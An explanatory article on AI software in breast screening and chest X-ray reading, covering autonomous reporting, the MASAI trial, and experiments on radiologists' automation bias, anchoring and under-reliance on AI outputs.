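Vara (2025) announced that on 15 October it had received a European certificate for its software to work as an independent second reader of mammograms, and said that no other AI on the market was authorised to do this. The certificate, or CE mark, allows a company to sell a device throughout the EU. It does not oblige screening programmes to use the device, and the European guideline group still suggests keeping both radiologists.

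If the remaining radiologist reads without seeing the software's opinion, people can defer to the software only when they discuss a case on which it and the radiologist disagree. A cancer that both miss never reaches that discussion. Hernström and colleagues cite studies from Sweden and Hungary in which one radiologist with AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists without it.

A more cautious version keeps both radiologists and adds the software as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which any mammogram the software scored above a set threshold went to the consensus discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This saves no readings, but it gives people a chance to catch a cancer that both radiologists missed.

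In the United States, a mammogram normally has only one reader, so there is no second reading for AI to replace, but AI is still in routine use. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI's developer, examines its deployment in screening across the country.

### Drafting the report

A draft report puts the software's findings into the document the radiologist will sign. The radiologist can edit it, but starts from the software's account of the scan. The draft also covers the parts of the image that look normal, so the radiologist has to check it for missing findings as well as wrong ones.

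One of the two ways to produce a draft report is to collect the findings of other programs and put them into the radiologist's usual template. HOPPR's Presto does this. It went on sale in June 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). The medical practice chooses which image-reading models supply the findings, and if one of them misses a fracture, the draft will omit it too.

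The other way is to have a model generate the text directly from the image. According to Hartsock and colleagues, most models of this type read chest X-rays, because there are large public collections of chest X-rays paired with their reports. There has been much less work on CT and MRI scans. Aidoc is developing a tool that would write preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, 2026). The tool received a Breakthrough designation in June 2026. Report-drafting software from a rival, Harrison.ai, received one in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Neither designation allows the company to sell its tool.

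### Reporting normal scans without a doctor

ChestLink was developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which the medical imaging company Sectra has since bought. The software looks for chest X-rays with nothing wrong. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains that ChestLink reports and signs off these X-rays without a radiologist and sends the rest to a prioritised worklist, with labels and overlays for up to 75 types of finding. Sectra recommends the fully autonomous mode for hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous one. ChestLink has a European certificate for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*.

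The threshold for this job has to be set extremely cautiously, because nobody will look again at an X-ray the software clears. Oxipit reports that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care. At those rates, it would have cleared about 1,700 of the 4,644 normal X-rays and sent the rest to a radiologist. It would also have wrongly cleared about ten of the 4,935 abnormal ones.

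The figure for missed disease may be too low. In the study by Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022), some of whom were from Oxipit, two radiologists re-examined an X-ray only when the software had classified it as normal and the original report had not. If both the software and the original radiologist missed something, the study would have counted the X-ray as normal.

Use is harder to establish than authorisation. Oxipit (2025) announced that Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, would pilot ChestLink to see how well automation and decision support worked in practice. This is evidence of a trial, but it gives little indication of how many X-rays hospitals now release unread.

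Breast screening reached the same point in September 2026, when Vara announced a European certificate for reporting clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, notes that the certificate covers only organised screening, not women who see a doctor about a lump. Constantin also points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode. Radiologists still read the mammograms in that study. Vara says that more than 60% of Germany's screening programme runs on its platform, but this figure does not measure unsupervised reading. The company does not expect screening programmes to adopt unsupervised reading immediately.

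Supervision moves from the individual mammogram to the system as a whole. Vara's monitoring software, ATMON, tracks the operating threshold at each site, changes in the X-ray equipment, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If any of these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* reports that ATMON also sets the threshold. The monitoring might catch a fault that affects hundreds of mammograms, but it would not catch one wrongly cleared cancer.

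In the first MASAI report, 77% of mammograms scored between 1 and 7, and radiologists found six cancers among these 30,464 women. If nobody had read these mammograms, the clinic would have saved a great deal of reading but missed the six cancers, at least until the next round. Radiologists also used information that was not in the images. Among women whose mammograms scored 1 to 9, they made 114 of 440 recalls because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that releases results automatically needs another way to act on reported symptoms.

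### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI support helps doctors comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. Randomised trials have tested AI support in both. MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography, ran at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists, and 172 women opted out.

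In the AI group, the software's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second could see the first's opinion. The software labelled roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were supposed to switch on the software's marks only at the end of their reading. In both groups, radiologists made the final decision and could send a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

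The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which followed the women for interval cancers.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
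| False positives (women recalled who did not have cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimated from the first 80,000 women's results that it would amount to 4.6 months' work for one radiologist, assuming 50 mammograms an hour.

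The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The upper end of that interval was just below the 20% limit, so the trial narrowly met its safety target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

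Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. The rise in sensitivity therefore came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only slightly from the 11 or so fewer that turned up later. Finding a cancer early is useful if it would otherwise have grown, but some cancers would never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue) and the other group had 45, but none of the increase was in the lowest-grade type, which is the least likely to need treatment. Longer follow-up would show whether the AI group has fewer cancers in later rounds.

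### What MASAI can say about deference

The AI group in the MASAI trial differed from the control group in several ways at once, including the number of readers, the order of the worklist, and the scores and marks shown to readers. No group had a single radiologist reading without AI, or two radiologists reading every mammogram with AI. The trial therefore shows what happened when a screening programme adopted the whole package, but not how much each part contributed.

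Lång and colleagues also treated the software's influence on radiologists as a benefit. They wanted a low score to make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. They concluded that the software had not caused harmful automation bias, since the rate of false positives had not risen. That is some evidence against a large net increase in commission errors, but weaker evidence about individual decisions, because the software could have caused some false alarms and prevented others.

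False positives give no information about omission errors. If a radiologist passed over a small tumour because the AI had given the mammogram a score of 3, the tumour might later appear as an interval cancer. But the total number of interval cancers would not show which ones the radiologist would have spotted without the score.

The radiologists did not always follow the software. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it had labelled extra high risk, although they had been told to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. But nobody knows which of these women the same radiologists would have recalled without AI. Several reader experiments have measured deference more directly, by showing doctors outputs that the researchers knew were wrong.

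Deference may also change with experience. After the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 20% more screen-detected cancers than the other group, and by the end of the trial it had 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have become more used to the software and trusted it more as they saw recalled women diagnosed with cancer. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead to overreliance. The trial used one version of one program at a single reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so it offers little guidance on how less experienced readers would respond to a program that was wrong more often.

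## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, including one's own observation. The term describes what some reviewers do but doesn't explain why. Automation bias can lead to over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output when the reviewer could have known it was wrong. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct output.

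### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots whose computers were taking over tasks such as navigating and diagnosing faults. For *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. They also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer's honest account of why they accepted an output may therefore be wrong.

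In *Automation*, Skitka tested whether people would have missed the same events without a computer. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

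| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid made students better overall but much worse on the events where it failed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) later found a similar pattern in *Automation bias*, a review of 74 studies from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. Most studies found that computer advice improved performance overall, but wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, doctors who got 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with bad advice.

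Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines in a simulated system. Correct safety alerts prevented many errors. But when the system failed to warn of a problem, students missed it about 25 to 33 percentage points more often than when they had no alerts. Between 52% and 66% of students acted on false alerts, depending on the type of task.

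The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias also occurs with AI, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Augmentation or erosion?* is more cautious about doctors, finding that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effect is.

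### Looking less closely where nothing is flagged

Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that a radiologist in a busy session may sign off an unmarked mammogram without a close look. If this is a common cause of error, reviewers should make more omission errors with software than without it, mainly in cases it did not flag. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when the software labels a case as normal.

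When software fails to mark a problem, it can lead a reviewer to miss it in at least two ways. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, distinguish between searching less and demanding stronger evidence. A radiologist who searches less may never look at the tumour. A radiologist who demands stronger evidence sees a faint shadow and would have recalled the woman if working alone, but dismisses the shadow because the software has not marked it. That second radiologist should also raise fewer false alarms. A teacher could likewise skim a paragraph that has no highlighting, or notice a weak argument and decide that it can't matter much because the program did not flag it.

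People often call it complacency when a reviewer accepts a wrong output. Alberdi and colleagues argue that this word blames the person for effects that may come from the tool's design. In their study of breast screening, marking software led some readers to make worse decisions on some cases, even though readers said they did not trust the software.

### Starting from the suggested mark

Anchoring happens when the first number or category people see pulls their later judgement towards it. A teacher who reads an essay carefully can still give a mark too close to the one the software suggested. Conti and colleagues describe a radiologist who notices spiky edges on a lump but plays them down because the AI has given it a low score. If reviewers are anchoring, their judgements should move towards the software's output whether it is too high or too low.

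Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgement} - \text{first judgement}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgement}}$$

Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 16, sees that the program suggests 12, and settles on 14. The teacher has moved halfway to the program's mark, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the teacher ignored the suggestion, and 1 means the teacher adopted it.

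Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44.

Weighting advice and one's own estimate about equally is usually sensible when both are equally accurate and their errors are independent, though people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice. More worryingly, the experts also moved their estimates towards bad predictions, though less than towards good ones.

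### Trust after a run of correct outputs

A reviewer who has seen a program get things right for months has good grounds for expecting it to be right again. If this trust explains why reviewers accept wrong outputs, they should catch a smaller share of errors from a reliable program than from an erratic one, and check less and less until they notice a mistake. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift. Bengio and colleagues add that early experiences with a system strongly shape later behaviour.

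People can defer to a machine without overrating it. Students in Skitka's study thought about 82% of the automated aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Differences in trust may still have mattered. In the study's table of correlations, students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, although Skitka's commentary describes the opposite relationship.

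The evidence on experience is also mixed. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* says people rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but familiarity with the technology can make them doubt their instincts. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, people with more years in pathology relied less on the AI.

### The effort and time that checking takes

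A reviewer may suspect that an output is wrong and still accept it because checking is too much work. If so, reviewers should defer more when checking takes more effort, even if their trust in the software stays the same. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably.

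People may also choose to rely on an aid they know is imperfect because they need their attention for something else, an explanation Alberdi and colleagues take from earlier research. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to having several tasks that compete for attention. But Rosbach and colleagues, citing Lyell's work, point out that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify.

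A radiologist can check a circled region in seconds, but has to read an entire unmarked mammogram to confirm that it is normal. A teacher who wants to check an essay score has to read and mark the essay, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

Time pressure should make reviewers more likely to accept wrong outputs, and Goddard and colleagues list it among the factors that affect automation bias, along with workload and task complexity. Experimental results have been less consistent. Lyell and colleagues found that interruptions and harder tasks made no difference. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. The experts changed a right answer to a wrong one equally often with and without the countdown (19 times out of 280 each), but the countdown increased the AI's weight in their estimates from 0.41 to 0.48. It also increased the average error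 of those wrong answers from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, though there were only 38 of them in total. A countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a long queue of scans or a weekend spent marking essays.

Software can create time pressure too. Alberdi and colleagues explain that a radiologist who has to work out why each false mark is there has less time for the rest of the image. The radiologist might then miss a tumour without deferring to the software.

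### Disagreeing with a machine alone

If a radiologist wrongly dismisses a flag from the software, the record shows that the software had found the cancer. If the radiologist accepts a wrong output, the software was wrong too. People who worry about blame should therefore be more likely to defer when others would see them overrule the software than when they can disagree privately.

There is less direct evidence that reviewers accept wrong outputs because they fear being solely responsible for a decision than there is for the other explanations. In one of Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but this does not show which came first. In another, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as those working alone. A partner should have reduced errors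 if this fear were a major cause. However, these students had little to lose by contradicting the aid.

Expecting to answer for a decision can also make people more careful. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

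### Why some deference is reasonable

A reviewer who gives less attention to cases that a good program has cleared is responding to a real difference in risk. The chance that a woman has cancer after the software has cleared her mammogram is

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)c}$$

where $p$ is the prevalence (the share of women who have cancer), $s$ is the software's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The top of the fraction is the share of all women whose cancer the software misses. The bottom is the share it clears, rightly or wrongly.

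In a hypothetical example, 0.6% of women screened have cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Among 10,000 women, 60 have cancer. The software flags 54 of them and misses six. It also clears 9,443 of the 9,940 healthy women. Six of the 9,449 women it clears therefore have cancer, or about 1 in 1,575, compared with 1 in 167 among all the women before the software read their mammograms.

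A radiologist who reads 5,000 of these mammograms a year would see about three with cancers that the software had missed. Some of those cancers may not be visible, so the radiologist could go a long time without any sign that the software misses cancers. With so little feedback, it is hard to tell whether the radiologist's trust in the software is justified or excessive.

Essay marking has no equivalent of disease prevalence, so the reason for a teacher to defer somewhat to the program is that averaging two independent judgements tends to reduce error. This benefit shrinks if the program learned from markers who share the teacher's habits, because the program and the teacher will then tend to make the same mistakes.

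### What deference can cost

The low risk in an unflagged case does not mean that the second look is useless. The share of cancers that the radiologist and the software find together is

$$\text{team sensitivity} = s\,a + (1-s)(1-d)\,h$$

$a$ is the chance that the radiologist accepts a correct flag, $d$ is the chance that the radiologist defers to the software when it has missed a cancer, and $h$ is the radiologist's own sensitivity on those missed cancers. The first term covers cancers that the software flags and the radiologist acts on, and the second covers cancers that only the radiologist finds.

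In another constructed illustration, let $s$ be 0.90, $a$ 0.95 and $h$ 0.70. The first term is 0.855. If the radiologist never defers on a missed cancer, the second term adds 0.07 and the team finds 92.5% of cancers. If the radiologist always defers, the second term is zero and the team finds 85.5%, which means about four more missed cancers among the 60 women with cancer in the earlier example.

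The software alone would flag 90% of cancers. A radiologist who always defers on unflagged cases makes the team less sensitive than the software, because he or she still rejects one correct flag in 20. With these numbers, the team detects more cancers than the software alone only if the radiologist defers on fewer than about 36% of the cancers the software misses. The formula leaves out false alarms, which a radiologist may prevent by rejecting wrong flags.

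The radiologist cannot limit the extra effort to the six missed cancers, because nobody knows which mammograms show them. Finding about four of them means reading all 9,449 unflagged mammograms properly, or roughly 2,250 for each cancer found. Independent reading would find fewer if the software tends to miss the cancers that people also find difficult. If $h$ were 0.30 instead of 0.70, it would find fewer than two.

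### How researchers measure overreliance

How often a reviewer agrees with the software doesn't, on its own, show whether the reviewer is deferring to it. Suppose a radiologist and a program each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 82, even if the radiologist never sees the program's answers. A radiologist who agrees with a different program on all 100 might be deferring every time, or might be checking each case and finding that the program is right.

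Agreeing with a wrong output does not prove that a reviewer deferred to the software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drugs. But some of these clinicians might have misread the heart tracing without the computer.

One way to measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs is to record their answers before and after they see the output, and count the changes from right to wrong. Goddard and colleagues call these changes negative consultations, and Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. In their own experiment, Rosbach and colleagues had experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells, and counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a certain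 genetic test. The experts changed from right to wrong in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and from wrong to right in 29, although on average their estimates were closer to the truth with the AI.

The 7% figure could understate or overstate how often wrong AI output led experts to change a correct answer to a wrong one. It is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so it would be higher if the researchers had counted only the cases where such a change was possible. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often that happens. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's output can also change how they use the software, so some clinics might adopt it as a safeguard.

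Another method is to have people judge the same cases with and without the software, as Skitka did with the six unannounced events. This can detect omission errors without asking anyone for a first answer. Researchers have to report results separately for cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong, because gains in one group can hide losses in the other. Alberdi and colleagues found this pattern with mammogram-marking software that earlier studies had judged helpful or harmless on average.

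Eye tracking can help explain an omission error by showing whether a radiologist looked at the tumour. The search missed it if the radiologist's gaze never reached it, but a gaze that rested on the tumour for some time suggests that the radiologist probably saw it and dismissed it. In marking, computer logs give similar but rougher evidence, such as whether a teacher opened an essay before approving its score. Both measures need to be compared with reviews done without the software.

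Researchers can measure anchoring even when an essay has no agreed right mark, by randomly giving teachers different suggested marks for it. Suppose teachers shown a 12 give an average of 13.5, and an equal number shown a 16 give an average of 15.5. The suggestions differ by four marks and the averages by two, so half of the gap carried over into the teachers' marks.

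## Experiments on doctors reading images with AI

Research on how software influences radiologists predates today's AI. Several studies suggested that early programs for marking mammograms, known as computer-aided detection, could make radiologists perform worse, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America. The breast-screening study by Alberdi and colleagues dates from this period.

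Some researchers have deliberately shown doctors wrong AI outputs to see how often the doctors accept them. Others have used the software's actual outputs, including its errors, and measured whether doctors read images better or worse overall. Doctors appear to trust the AI too much in most of the experiments with deliberate errors, but they gave it too little weight in the largest experiment without them.

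### Misleading suggestions

Radiologists sum up a mammogram in a BI-RADS category. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, 3 usually leads to another scan after a few months, and 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists categorise 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

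| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 misleading cases, inexperienced radiologists got two or three right on average, while very experienced ones got five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Dratsch told RSNA that the team had expected wrong suggestions to mislead less experienced readers but was surprised that they affected highly experienced ones too.

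The gap between the two columns probably overstates the harm. The radiologists saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so we don't know how many of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions they would have got right alone. Exact BI-RADS categories are hard to agree on. In a later study of trainees, described below, readers working without AI matched two experts' category only 47% of the time. If the inexperienced radiologists would have done about as well on the 12 cases without AI, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by roughly 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect but smaller than the 60-point gap between the columns.

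The middle column also shows some under-reliance. All three groups gave the wrong category to nearly one in five mammograms for which the software had displayed the right one.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a sharper divide between junior and senior trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) written descriptions of 15 fictional breast cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo produced and two radiologists checked. Each description came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each resident saw only one version.

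Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For the cancers alone, the figure fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Their median confidence in the misleading estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents.

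The residents in this experiment saw no images. They were given a description that listed the findings, so they could not overlook a tumour and only had to decide whether to believe the findings or the number. This makes the experiment a fairly pure test of whether doctors will trust a number over evidence in plain view, but a poor guide to how residents search a scan. Each group also had only ten residents, and half of all the estimates were misleading, a much higher rate than any hospital would knowingly accept.

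### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested omission errors with real mammograms and a commercial AI program, Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit, which marked any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose the cases to include errors that Lunit had already made. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 healthy women.

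The software left 14 cancers unmarked. A typical reader found ten of them without the software but only five or six with it, a median sensitivity of 71% versus 39%.

On the 14 healthy women with false marks, specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, so readers wrongly recalled fewer of them, contrary to what a theory of commission errors would predict. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one woman with a normal mammogram whom six of the ten readers would have recalled unaided. Lunit put three marks on the image, with scores between 10 and 35, and only two readers then recalled her. The low scores may have reassured them.

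A simpler explanation for both results is that the readers became less willing to recall anyone, which would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. As Alberdi and colleagues suggested, readers may demand stronger evidence when software has not marked a region, and this could produce part of the shift. Familiarity with the cases could also contribute, since the reading without AI always came first. A second group that read the cases twice without AI would have shown how much changes on a repeat reading.

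The eye tracking suggests that readers searched a little less. On the cases with missed cancers, they fixated 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it. That is a drop of about 6%, but sensitivity fell by nearly half, so reduced searching may not be the main explanation. The fixation rate also doesn't show whether a reader looked at the tumour and dismissed it or never looked at it.

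The median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers advise developers to focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding many more marks, which would slow readers. Developers can't fully satisfy both pieces of advice by moving the operating threshold alone.

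### Mistakes the software makes by itself

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents in Romania with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging categorised 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they looked at the same images with a commercial AI program, BreastView, and their own earlier answers in front of them. The study did not plant errors or select cases for them.

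The residents changed the category in 216 of 2,230 readings, or 9.7%. Of those changes, 131 brought them closer to the category two experts had agreed on, and 80 took them further away. The changes mostly followed the software. Where it found nothing, the residents lowered 67 categories and raised 12. Where it indicated high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered 3.

The residents also gave a reason for each change. In 79 cases the software had marked something they had overlooked, and in 70 they trusted it more than their first judgement. The remaining reasons were unclear. The software is meant to catch overlooked findings. Trusting it over one's own judgement can also be reasonable, but a doctor who does so is no longer checking the output against the image.

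When the residents looked again with the software, their confidence rose in 372 readings and fell in 57, but their exact agreement with the experts barely changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. They got better at identifying the breasts that the experts put in category 4 or 5, with agreement rising from 72.0% to 82.3%. Since nobody looked again without the software, some of these changes might have come from the second look alone.

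The pathology experts in the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues also became more confident with AI, but with better grounds, because the average error in their estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Their estimates improved even though the AI was highly accurate on only about half of the images and some of the experts' right answers became wrong. The experts seemed reluctant to accept a prediction that contradicted their first answer, whether or not the prediction was correct. The same people can therefore both defer to AI and under-rely on it during the same task, and an average improvement can hide both.

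### Who decides that the software was wrong

Taib and colleagues used pathology results or three years of follow-up to establish which women had cancer. Many other experiments have to rely on expert opinion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, examined how much such experiments' findings depend on which experts provide the reference answers. Their readers were 51 Hungarian high-school students, so the results are a poor guide to how doctors behave, but the choice of experts can also affect how doctors' readings are scored.

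The students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a program that agreed with the official labels 70% of the time. About half of them used the program first, and the two sessions were 28 days apart. The program raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the labels in a public database. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays again and judged 23 of them too uncertain to classify. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

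The students' answers were the same in both calculations. Most of the apparent benefit had come from X-rays on which the panel could not give a clear answer, where the program had steered students towards the database's label. Overreliance also fell, from 15.6% of answers to 7.8%. Just over half of that drop came from leaving out the uncertain X-rays, and the rest came from using the panel's answers.

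The panel members often disagreed, so their grades are not necessarily better than the database's. A reader who "wrongly" accepts an output may be agreeing with one group of experts over another. This weakens precise claims about how often people over-rely on AI in borderline cases, but it hardly affects the result for the missed cancers in the eye-tracking experiment.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

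The largest of these experiments, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), had very different results. Its participants were 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for hospitals. They read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also the patient's clinical history, the AI's probability for each finding, or both. For each finding, they moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers.

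The AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which CheXpert could not use, reduced their error by 4%.

Average accuracy barely changed because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI's prediction strongly indicated that a finding was absent, and got worse when the prediction was near the middle of the scale. They also tended to improve when they had been unsure, and to get worse when they had already been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

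To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information. In simplified notation, their model is

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = d \cdot \log(\text{odds from own reading}) + b \cdot \log(\text{strength of the AI's evidence})$$

The odds are the chance that the finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A reader who combined their own reading with the AI's prediction perfectly would have $d = b = 1$. The estimates for the radiologists were 0.88 for their own reading and 0.26 for the AI.

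Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding, which is odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction is ten times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent, and its evidence is independent of the radiologist's. Perfect weighting would give odds of 2.5, or a 71% chance. The estimated weights give odds of about 0.54, or 35%, so the radiologist moves in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and it is under-reliance whenever the AI is right.

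Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why some readings got worse, since even a small step in the right direction helps. The researchers found that the radiologists also made a second mistake, which was to treat the AI as an independent source although its prediction was based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%. The AI's estimate is 30%, partly because of the same shadow. For an uncommon finding, 30% is high, so the radiologist takes it as further evidence and raises the estimate. But the radiologist had already counted the shadow. If the AI usually gives higher figures for X-rays with shadows like this one, its 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when a perfect combination of the two sources would have lowered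 them.

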